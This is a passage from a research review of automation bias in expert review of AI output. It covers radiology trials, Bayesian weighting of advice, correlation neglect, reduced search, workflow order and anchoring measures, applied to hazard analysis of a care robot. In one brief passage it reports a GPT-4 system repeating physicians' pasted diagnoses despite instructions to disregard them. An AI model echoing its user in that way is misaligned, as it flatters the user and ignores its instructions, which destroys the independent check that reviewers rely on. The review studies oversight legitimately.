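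It also makes an AI's overall accuracy a poor guide to its value. Strigini and colleagues give an invented but realistic example in which 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. The computer misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones, and readers using it miss 18.9% overall. Making the computer ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer would reduce its overall miss rate from 10.4% to 4.7%, but readers would still miss 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers would reduce the computer's miss rate only to 6.7%, but would reduce the readers' miss rate to 17.1%. This supports Radpour's complaint about judging an AI by its accuracy alone, even though it weakens the calculation behind the 94%.

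An AI would be most useful if it caught the problems people tend to miss. Lehnen and colleagues found some evidence of this for invasive lobular cancer, where the AI caught 13 of 14 cases and the average radiologist caught 7. For triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, the AI caught 8 of 12 and the average radiologist about 10. The numbers are small, but the overlap between the AI's weaknesses and people's seems to vary greatly with the kind of problem.

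### How reliance makes errors overlap

Radpour accepts that redundancy can fail, and calls correlated errors "the most dangerous regime". They can arise when people defer uncritically to an AI that is wrong. If the robot engineer takes the AI's silence to mean that no hazard exists, the engineer also misses any hazard the AI misses, and r falls below 1. Radpour expects the errors to stay largely unrelated as long as the AI only advises or audits, but gives no measurements of how often people and AI miss the same hazards. Radpour calls for future tests to measure this and whether people act on the AI's correct warnings.

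Requiring reviewers to look for themselves first may not be enough. Strigini and colleagues point out that a radiologist told to examine a scan before looking at the computer's marks can still drift, perhaps unconsciously, into examining both together, which is faster. Without a recorded first judgement, nobody would know this had happened.

Some cases are hard for both the AI and the reviewer, and researchers can mistake this shared difficulty for reliance on the AI. In Jung and colleagues' data, radiologists found 76% of the cancers that the AI found and only 21% of those it missed. Shared difficulty is a much more likely explanation for this gap than reliance, because the comparison used the radiologists' original reports and a separate AI analysis. If the radiologists had seen the AI's marks while reading, the same gap might have looked like severe automation bias. Strigini and colleagues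 warn that splitting cases into "easy" and "difficult" may not solve the problem, because difficulty still varies within each group.

The detection ratio avoids this mistake if researchers measure detection with and without the AI's output on the same AI-missed items, because those items, however hard they are, are equally hard in both conditions. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, had data of this kind from 50 readers who interpreted the same 180 mammograms with and without computer support.

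## The view that experts often give AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found signs that experts give AI too little weight, whereas Siddique and Stein fear that experts lean on it too heavily. They gave 227 radiologists help from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's, as a study of anchoring would predict, but the radiologists gave the AI far less weight than its record justified. On this view, movement towards an AI is a bias only when it goes further than the evidence warrants, so researchers have to work out how far the reviewer should have moved.

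### How far a reviewer should move

Suppose the robot engineer has to judge whether the care robot could tip over when a user leans on it. Before anyone studies the design, the probability is 50%. The engineer studies it and estimates 30%. The AI then estimates 90%, and nine in ten of the problems it rates at 90% turn out to be real.

If the engineer and the AI used separate evidence, Bayes' rule tells the engineer to multiply the odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1:

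(3/7) × 9 = 27/7, a probability of 79%

The engineer should move from 30% to 79%, which is 82% of the distance to the AI's figure (a fraction known as the weight of advice). Researchers who treated all movement as anchoring would record this correct update as a severe bias.

Now suppose that both of them relied on the same stability test. The test result triples the odds of tipping, and the engineer's 30% already includes it. The AI's odds of 9 combine a factor of 3 from the test with a factor of 3 from evidence the engineer hasn't seen. Only the second factor is new:

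(3/7) × 3 = 9/7, a probability of 56%

The engineer should now move only 44% of the distance. One who went to 79% would have counted the test twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. Ending at 56% is correct in this case but would have underused the AI in the first, even though the two opinions are the same in both.

Even an ideal reviewer will sometimes make an error by following an AI. The AI's 90% judgments are wrong one time in ten, and the engineer who correctly moved to 79% then ends up further from the truth than before. This matters for experiments that plant wrong advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study, for example, the drop in accuracy measures the harm from a wrong suggestion. To call all of that drop bias, we would also need to know how reliable the radiologists had reason to think the AI was.

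When an AI doesn't list a hazard, that is also some evidence that the hazard isn't real. Siddique's AI lists 65% of real hazards. If it never lists a false one, an engineer who is 50% sure of a hazard it didn't list should drop to 26%, assuming the engineer's evidence is independent of the AI's. Some of the self-doubt that Siddique counts as a loss is therefore reasonable. The engineer should usually still report the finding, because a 26% chance of a serious injury belongs in any hazard report.

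### The radiology experiment

The experiment ran from January to May 2022, according to the trial's registry entry, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023). The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, gave a probability for each possible condition, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, one affecting the lungs and one affecting the heart and central chest. Each case came in one of four forms: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, or all three. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

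Definitive tests don't exist for most of these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. They also used three designs, because each has a different weakness.

| Radiologists | What each one did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 cases once, 15 in each form | No comparison of one person on one case |
| 33 | Read 60 cases in all four forms, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a case |
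| 35 | Read 50 cases without AI, then again with it | A second reading might help by itself |

When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their answers were about 18% closer to the AI's. On average, their answers were no closer to the specialists', even though the AI alone did better than 78% of the radiologists. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. A simple statistical formula that combined the unaided readings with the AI's probabilities would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, so they could have gained more from the AI.

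Although the average effect was zero, the AI helped radiologists when it gave a condition a very low probability and made them worse when it gave a middling one. Extra information can't make an ideal user worse on average in either group of cases, so the radiologists were making mistakes in how they used it.

### Two errors in how radiologists updated

To identify the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to 11,420 pairs of readings, in which the same radiologist had judged the same case with and without AI:

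log odds with AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds without AI) + error

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the AI's output when the condition is present divided by its probability when the condition is absent. If b and d are both 1 and the radiologist judges this strength correctly, the equation is Bayes' rule. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist underweights the AI's evidence relative to their own, which the researchers call automation neglect.

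The other possible mistake is misjudging the strength of the AI's output as evidence. The correct strength depends on how much the output adds to what the radiologist has already seen. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the output and their own reading treats the output as if they had never looked at the X-ray.

Because nobody can directly observe what a radiologist has seen, the researchers used each radiologist's unaided probabilities for all of a patient's conditions as a substitute. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' verdict from those probabilities and the AI's, and treated the model's predictions as the answers an ideal user would have reached.

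The equation fitted best with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, and with radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Versions that assumed they allowed for the overlap fitted much worse. With b at 0.26, AI evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. In the tipping example, these weights would move the engineer from 30% to 46%, which is too low whether or not the engineer and the AI share the stability test.

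Underweighting alone would waste some of the AI's help without making anyone worse off, but ignoring the overlap can lead a radiologist to adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Only about 15% of the verdicts were positive, so an AI probability of 30% looks like a warning. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow would expect the AI to give a higher figure, so 30% should reassure them. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own, whereas ideal users would have lowered theirs.

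In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent led the radiologist in the wrong direction, and AI help increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, it led in the right direction without overstating the evidence, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining half, it led in the right direction but overstated the evidence, and the error rose by 0.032. Across all readings, these effects nearly cancel out.

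Distrust probably doesn't explain the underweighting. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and everyone had seen 50 examples of its output before starting. A chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

### When double-counting outweighs the gain

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when correlation neglect makes an AI harmful. For squared error and some related measures, they show that:

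gain from AI = value of its new information − penalty for misusing it

The first term is the improvement an ideal user would get. The second is the distance between the ideal user's answers and the real user's. Overlap is measured as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

In a simple case of their model, an engineer estimates the robot's stopping distance from ten equally informative test reports, and an AI estimates it from five. The engineer knows how much evidence each estimate rests on but treats the two as independent.

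| AI's reports that the engineer already has | Change in the engineer's average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | −33% |
| 3 of 5 | −7% |
| 4 of 5 | +2% |
| 5 of 5 | +11% |

When all five reports are shared, the AI adds no information, so its only effect is the penalty. An AI with more evidence of its own would do less damage. But Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays about the same as an AI improves, as long as it draws on the same sources. Engineers and AI systems often work from the same design documents, so overlap in hazard analysis could be high.

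Underweighting AI offers some protection when its evidence isn't new. Suppose the engineer gives each of the AI's reports 30% of the weight they give each of their own, roughly the ratio of b to d among the radiologists. The error then falls by 21% instead of 33% when all five reports are new, but rises by only 2% instead of 11% when none are. Persuading experts to trust AI more could therefore increase their errors if they don't also know which evidence they and the AI have in common.

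### Doubts about the estimates

The figure of 0.26 depends on treating radiologists' stated probabilities as accurate. People who say "90%" may be right only 70% of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the unaided probabilities with how often such statements matched the specialists' verdict, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. The radiologists still underused both kinds of evidence, but they hardly favoured their own. The version of the model in which they ignored the overlap still fitted best, so the evidence for correlation neglect is stronger than the evidence that radiologists favour their own evidence over the AI's.

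Whether the AI outperforms radiologists also depends on who defines the right answer. It did better than 78% of them when the five specialists set the standard, but only 43% when the standard was the consensus of the other radiologists in the trial who had the clinical history. Shared habits may raise the radiologists' scores on the second measure, but the choice of standard clearly affects how much weight the AI deserves.

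The results are also averages, and individual radiologists differed. AI help improved performance for 48% of them, and the weights varied from person to person. CheXpert, from 2019, gave a probability for each condition, which is very different from a fluent hazard table written by a current language model. The researchers leave open whether their findings extend to generative AI.

### When nobody knows how accurate the AI is

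Reviewers often get a label such as "high risk" without a probability or a record of accuracy. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested how people respond to such advice. DGP stands for data-generating process, which here means the way the AI arrives at its recommendations. They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs each and asked them to estimate the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates.

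The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose by about 4 points, from 61.8% to 66.2%, whereas copying the AI would have raised it by more than 14. They left 78.6% of their answers unchanged, partly because many already agreed with the AI. But fitting a version of the log-odds equation gave a weight of 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for the participant's first answer, so participants underweighted the AI, as the radiologists did. Half the participants had learned how accurate the AI was, but they updated their answers in much the same way as the rest.

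However, the equation predicted people's answers poorly. Participants with extreme beliefs moved more than those near 50%, whereas the equation implies they will barely move, because the same evidence changes a probability less when that probability is near 0% or 100%. Those who had given a probability of 10% or less, and then saw "More likely Over 21", raised their average answer from 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who had been just below 50% moved by only about 8 points. The equation captured 42% of the predictable variation in people's answers, while a simpler rule captured 91%. Under that rule, people keep their answer if it agrees with the AI and otherwise move part of the way to 50%.

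This result suggests that b and d could be misleading when the AI's output is a label, as many severity ratings are. It doesn't overturn the radiology estimates, because the participants were lay people judging faces and the radiologists received probabilities.

Kovach and colleagues also point out that when the AI's workings are unknown, there is no single correct answer to compare people's answers with. For example, a participant might be 80% sure that someone is over 21 and then see the AI's label, "More likely Over 21". The AI gives that label to 83% of people who are over 21 and 30% of those who aren't. If its evidence were independent of the participant's, the right answer would be 92%. But both judgments are based on the same face, and nobody told the participants how the AI's errors related to their own, so almost any shift is defensible under some assumption about that relationship.

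### Why a rational reviewer might search less

So far, the reviewer has had a fixed set of evidence to combine with the AI's. In a hazard analysis, the engineer also decides how long to keep looking. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that AI advice can reduce a person's own search and make their decisions worse, even without any bias.

In a hypothetical set of 100 care robot designs, 20 have a hazard in how the robot interprets speech. An engineer who spends an afternoon searching a design always finds the hazard if it is there. Each search takes 1 unit of effort, and letting a hazard through is as bad for the engineer as losing 8 units. Without AI, skipping a search has an expected loss of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 units, which is more than the 1 unit the search takes, so the engineer searches every design and finds all 20 hazards.

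Now an AI flags 10 of the 20, with no false alarms. Of the 90 designs it doesn't flag, 10 have the hazard. The expected cost of skipping a search falls to (10/90) × 8 = 0.89, which is less than the cost of searching. The engineer therefore stops searching the unflagged designs and misses those 10 hazards. The detection ratio r is 0, although the engineer has judged every probability correctly. The engineer is also better off, because the average cost per design has fallen from 1 to 0.8.

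Chen and colleagues reach a similar result in a more general model. They judge decisions without subtracting the effort behind them, since employers often can't see that effort. In their model, advice never lowers the quality of decisions when there are two possible states of the world, but it can when there are three. In their example, a treatment greatly helps severe cases, slightly helps low-risk ones and harms a third group. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip further tests that would have improved the decision. With four states, it can also draw attention from high-stakes questions to less important ones. As advice becomes more informative, the quality of decisions can fall before it rises.

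The robot example has only two states, hazard or no hazard, but the advice still does harm because the search takes an afternoon however unlikely the hazard has become. In Chen and colleagues' model, a search takes less effort when less uncertainty remains. Hazard analysis probably involves a good deal of fixed effort, because an engineer has to read the documents before finding anything, so having only two states may be less reassuring there than the theorem suggests.

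A fall in search can be rational for the engineer and still be harmful, because the engineer weighs their own effort against their own share of the consequences, and anyone the robot injures bears far more. A safety process may also rely on the engineer's search as a second, independent check. In Radpour's laboratory example, the share of hazards detected falls from 94% to the AI's 70% if the researcher reasonably decides that the AI's list is good enough.

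The right remedy depends on why engineers search less when they have AI output. If they aren't biased, warning them about bias won't change their behaviour, but rewarding them for finding hazards the AI missed might. An experiment could vary that reward and measure whether engineers search more. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' trial showed no sign of cutting back and took 4% longer with AI, but reading one X-ray leaves less room for skipping work than analysing a whole robot.

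### Reporting a benchmark as well as a shift

A study of ratings therefore has to report how far reviewers moved and how far they should have moved. Researchers need verified answers to estimate the second. They can fit a model that predicts the verified answer from the reviewer's unaided rating and the AI's rating, then use its predictions as a benchmark for the final ratings. They should test the model on cases it wasn't fitted to, or the benchmark will look better than any real reviewer could be. If a study is too small to estimate how much the reviewer's evidence overlaps with the AI's, it can give benchmarks under several assumptions, such as the 79% and 56% in the tipping example.

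A study of search needs a different benchmark. Letting r fall may be the best choice for the reviewer even if it leaves the team below the break-even value, so researchers should report r alongside that value and describe what reviewers stood to gain from looking further. Many severity ratings in safety engineering have no verified answer, so a study of them can report only the shift.

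## The view that the workflow sets the size of the effect

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave an AI too little weight, while many of those in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study made errors by following one. On a fourth view, these results are compatible because the effect of AI output on experts depends on when the AI's answer appears, how the screen presents it, how much work it takes to disagree and who is accountable for mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. If so, researchers should compare workflows instead of trying to estimate a trait of experts.

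### Wrong advice on 200 mammograms

Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, led a 2026 study in *European Radiology* that varied both order and interface. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with an AI's rating of how suspicious the mammogram looked, and with the rating plus a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but still plausible.

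In some cases the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own decision, and in others only after a first reading. Each of the six radiologists saw 60 shifted ratings, so there were 360 chances to follow wrong advice, half in each order.

| Followed the wrong rating | AI shown first | AI shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| Rating with heatmap | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

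Experience helped somewhat. When the AI came first and gave only a rating, the two least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases and the two most experienced in 30.0%.

The heatmaps seem to have mattered far more than the order, though probably by less than the table suggests. They came in the last phase, when the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice, so practice or memory may explain part of the improvement. The study's adjusted statistical model also gives a smaller effect, with an odds ratio of 0.56 that would cut the AI-first rate by a third, from 36.1% to about 24%. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, found that radiologists often consulted a heatmap, but diagnostic error did not differ significantly between groups given different kinds of explanation.

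Pesapane's team warn against reading the percentages as rates for real screening. The study took place at a single centre, half the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a deployed system would be. They present the study as a demonstration that the bias exists and that design can change it.

The size of the effect varies widely across other mammogram studies. Radiologists in the pilot study were wrong 72% of the time after consulting an incorrect suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues' AI was wrong about as often as Pesapane's, yet their least experienced readers lost 60 percentage points of accuracy. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch's team made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. That may have made the later errors more persuasive, but the readers and cases also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

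### Why order made so little difference

The two orders differed by only four cases in 180. This weakens the argument for an initial unaided reading, which Pesapane's team suggests as part of a safer workflow.

The study may have been too small to detect a benefit. Even if we treat all 360 readings as independent, the 95% confidence interval ranges from AI-first being 12 points worse to it being 8 points better. Readings by the same six people aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

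The two percentages also measure different things. As AuntMinnieEurope describes it, the AI-second rate counts correct first answers that a radiologist changed to match the wrong rating. The AI-first rate may include mistakes the radiologist would have made unaided, and removing them would make AI-first review look better. The 180 AI-second cases also include any where the radiologist's first answer was already wrong, leaving no correct answer to abandon. On the mammograms with unshifted ratings, unaided accuracy was 86.2%. If the radiologists' first answers were right equally often in these 180 cases, they abandoned about 39% of their correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

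That is a high rate for people who had already committed to an answer. Some of them may have changed their minds after looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised a mammogram rating after seeing AI output. Their reasons were split fairly evenly among an overlooked finding that the AI had highlighted, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons.

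### Who goes first in clinical imaging

Order had more effect in an earlier experiment. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight gave provisional answers before seeing it. The AI displayed a red flag beside any finding it rated at least 60% likely.

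When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the independent-first group 65%. The gap was 11 points for findings that weren't critical to the animal's health and only 2 points for those that were. When the AI raised no flag, the groups reported findings at almost the same rate, 7% and 8%.

The 60% cut-off also offers a way to measure the flag's influence. A finding the AI rates at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one it rates at 59%, but only the first gets a flag. A jump in reporting at 60% therefore suggests that radiologists are responding to the flag. The jump was 24 points in the AI-first group and 11 in the independent-first group. The independent-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI, so the flag probably explains little of its jump. The 13-point difference between the groups is a better guide to the effect of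 seeing the flag first. This method doesn't require verified answers, so it would be useful in hazard analysis if the AI gave each hazard a score.

Greater influence did not clearly raise or lower accuracy, which was 91% with the AI first and 90% with it second. On the findings where the right answer was most certain, the AI-first group was slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

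The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' independent-first group revised 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. The Milan radiologists revised at least a third of their correct answers when the AI's rating was wrong. Both groups answered before seeing the AI's output, so we can infer little from the label "independent-first" about how well a workflow protects reviewers from anchoring. A one-category change to a rating may be easier to accept than a reversal from "absent" to "present". The veterinary radiologists may also have been reluctant to reopen a finished case, which would make them disregard good advice as well as bad.

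*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it mattered if the AI or the physician went first, using 70 physicians who diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4. Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without it. The 3-point difference between the orders wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

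Everett and colleagues' study is a poor test of Siddique's prediction that AI-first review does worse, because in Siddique's example the AI is weaker than the expert. Everett and colleagues' AI scored close to 90% on its own, so physicians had much to gain by following it. The written cases also gave physicians the evidence, so there was less to search for than in a hazard analysis.

The trial revealed a weakness in having the expert go first. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI went first. The AI did this despite instructions to disregard the physician's answers. A safety team that wants an independent second list should therefore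 keep the engineer's list out of the AI's input.

### Forcing a first answer

Requiring people to answer first is one kind of "cognitive forcing", a design meant to keep them from quickly accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

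When the AI missed the right ingredient, participants who immediately saw its suggestion found that ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing designs and 49% without AI. Dividing by the rate without AI gives detection ratios of 0.16 for immediate suggestions and 0.55 for forcing. The AI also proposed a wrong ingredient in these cases, so the ratios combine omission and commission errors.

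This is good evidence that a workflow can change the size of the effect, because the task and the AI stayed the same while r more than tripled. But the participants were lay people. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may have come simply from slowing people down. Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%).

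Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. That might explain why a heatmap could help, since a radiologist can quickly look at the highlighted area. Checking an AI's argument that a robot has no other hazards could take as long as the original analysis.

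### The effort of disagreeing

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied how much effort it took to correct an AI. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas tables. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one.

Workers who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence that extra effort makes people less likely to correct an AI's errors. These workers did accept more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), although Beck and colleagues found no difference after adjusting for workers' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people less willing to call any figure wrong, so its effect on accuracy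 depends on how often the AI errs.

Hazard tables can create a similar imbalance. An engineer who accepts the AI's list as complete writes nothing, but one who adds a hazard may have to fill in its causes, severity and safeguards. That could lower r even if the engineer thinks of as many hazards as before. A company could test this by letting engineers add a hazard in one line and fill in the details later.

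The kind of error made a much larger difference than the correction rule. Workers caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. Since everyone saw AI suggestions, the experiment can't show how many of those errors workers would have caught unaided.

### Accountability and the people doing the review

Financial incentives have had inconsistent effects. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no clear difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that financial stakes made participants more likely to override AI advice and improved their accuracy.

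In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) varied who was responsible for mistakes. Ninety-six physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's answer and could then revise their own. Final accuracy was 59.2% in the control group and 59.6% among physicians who bore full responsibility. It was 49.6% among those who shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers, and 71.7% among those who were reminded of responsibility when they and the AI disagreed.

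The order was the same for everyone, yet accuracy differed by 22 points between the best and worst groups. With only 24 physicians in each group, the exact figures are unreliable. The reason for the difference is also unclear, because the equal-responsibility and reminder groups both revised their answers more often than the control group, but only the reminder group improved. The trial suggests that making experts fully responsible may not be enough to make them check the AI more effectively.

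Other conditions can change the severity of errors without changing their number. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, time pressure left the rate of automation bias about the same but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Workflow can't be the whole explanation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias rates of 3.9% among West Point cadets and 9.0% among members of the public on the same identification task. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did, and sceptics caught more errors. A study comparing workflows therefore needs to assign reviewers to them at random, or differences between the reviewers could be mistaken for an effect of the workflow.

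### Whether a safety case could use the numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If every change to the screen layout or sign-off rules changed the effect unpredictably, earlier studies could not support a safety case's claims about the next review, and a company would have to run a new experiment for each project. At that extreme, the workflow view would also undermine the advice drawn from it, because a finding that heatmaps help at a hospital in Milan would not apply to any other hospital.

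Part of the answer is that engineers already use numbers that apply only under stated conditions. An electronic component's failure rate, for example, depends on its temperature and load. A safety case could likewise cite r for a particular workflow, AI version, kind of hazard and type of expert, and require a new measurement if any of these changed.

Testing each workflow separately quickly requires many experiments. Two options each for order, interface, effort and accountability make 16 workflows, even without varying the AI or the experts. Some results will therefore have to be applied to workflows that weren't tested, and a cautious company could use the lowest r found in any similar workflow. The care robot's break-even value is 0.67, so if r never fell below 0.75 in those workflows, the company could conclude that the AI's list helps without knowing the exact r for its own workflow.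 Separately, values from experiments may not hold in real engineering work.

### What would support each side

In the best test, researchers would randomly assign engineers to different workflows and give them all the same AI list and the same seeded hazards, which are known hazards planted to score detection. They would then repeat the experiment with other teams and systems.

A general constant would be plausible if r were nearly the same in every workflow. Suppose r averages 0.8 across many workflows and is roughly normally distributed. If its true standard deviation is 0.03, about 95% of workflows would fall between 0.74 and 0.86. That whole range is above the robot's break-even value, so the average would be good enough for most purposes. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the range is 0.5 to 1.1, and a company can't tell from the average whether its own workflow helps or harms. To estimate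 the true standard deviation, researchers would have to subtract sampling error from the observed spread, because small studies give scattered values of r even when the true value is constant.

To show that an effect is about the same size in two workflows, researchers should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. A non-significant difference, as in Everett and colleagues' trial, isn't evidence that the effect is the same in both.

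The workflow view would gain support if r varied widely and the same designs did best in each new team. Siddique's version predicts more specifically that r will be much lower in AI-first review than in independent-first review. Experiments with experts have so far given that prediction little support, although none measured r in an open-ended search for hazards. If the best design changed from one team to the next, neither a constant nor a ranking of workflows would be reliable, and each company would have to measure its own reviewers.

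## How far do experts' ratings move towards the AI's?

When an AI's rating of "low" leads an engineer to change theirs from "critical" to "medium", researchers can express the shift as a fraction, where 0 means the engineer ignored the AI's rating and 1 means the engineer adopted it. There are several formulas for this fraction, and they can give very different results for the same ratings. Most of them can also give a high fraction even when the expert never saw the AI's output.

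### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), asked a calibration group to estimate quantities without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as low and high anchors for other people. These participants said whether the true value was above or below the anchor before giving their own estimate. The index is:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

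In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, for example, people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who had first considered 10%, and 45% among those who had first considered 65%. The index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for people. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large effect on average. The effect varied greatly between experiments, and it shrank or vanished when the anchor was a random number or people had an incentive.

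Anchors also had large effects on doctors' judgements in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007), and holding the doctors accountable did not reduce these effects. However, the doctors' treatment choices did not differ between high and low anchors. A study of severity ratings should therefore also record what the engineer decides to do about each hazard, because a rating can move without changing the decision.

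The index is hard to apply to an ordinary AI draft because the draft gives every engineer the same value for a hazard. It also describes a group, so it can't show whether everyone's ratings moved a little or a few people's moved a lot.

Scoring each person separately doesn't solve this. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, calculated four common scores for 78 people who answered up to 17 questions. The anchors shifted the group's answers on 14 of the questions, even though participants had read about anchoring beforehand and been told to resist it. But a person's score on some questions barely predicted their score on the others. Reliability, which would be 1 for a perfectly consistent measure, was 0.15 for the best score and effectively zero for the other three. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility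 to Anchoring are Unreliable*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 50,000 estimates. Such scores are too unreliable for a company to use to pick out reviewers who resist anchoring.

### Weight of advice and its variants

Many studies of advice collect a first estimate from each person, which lets them measure movement directly:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

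An expert who starts at 50, sees 40 and ends at 45 has a weight of 0.5. If the expert's first estimate equals the AI's, the formula divides by zero and researchers have to drop the case. A near match can produce an extreme weight. For example, an expert who starts at 50, sees 49 and ends at 55 has a weight of −5.

Researchers often clip such values, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Clipping can make the AI appear to influence experts when it doesn't. Two experts who ignore the AI and change their estimates at random might score −0.4 and 0.4, which average 0 before clipping and 0.2 after.

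Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised version that always falls between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI's| + |final − first|)

This formula fails only when all three values are identical, but it ignores the direction of movement. An expert who moves away from the AI still gets a positive score, as the last row shows for a first estimate of 50 and an AI estimate of 40:

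| Final estimate | Weight of advice | After clipping | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 38 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 60 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Regression avoids the division altogether. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose estimating the weights from all the ratings together, with a model that allows for differences between people. A version with both expert and item effects is:

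final estimate = constant + b × first estimate + c × AI's estimate + expert effect + item effect + error

The coefficient c measures the AI's influence. The expert effect allows for a person who rates everything high, and the item effect allows for a case that everyone rates high. If the expert and the AI usually agree, the model can't separate b from c. If every expert sees the same AI value for an item, c can't be estimated in a model with a separate fixed effect for each item, because those effects already account for all the variation in the AI's values.

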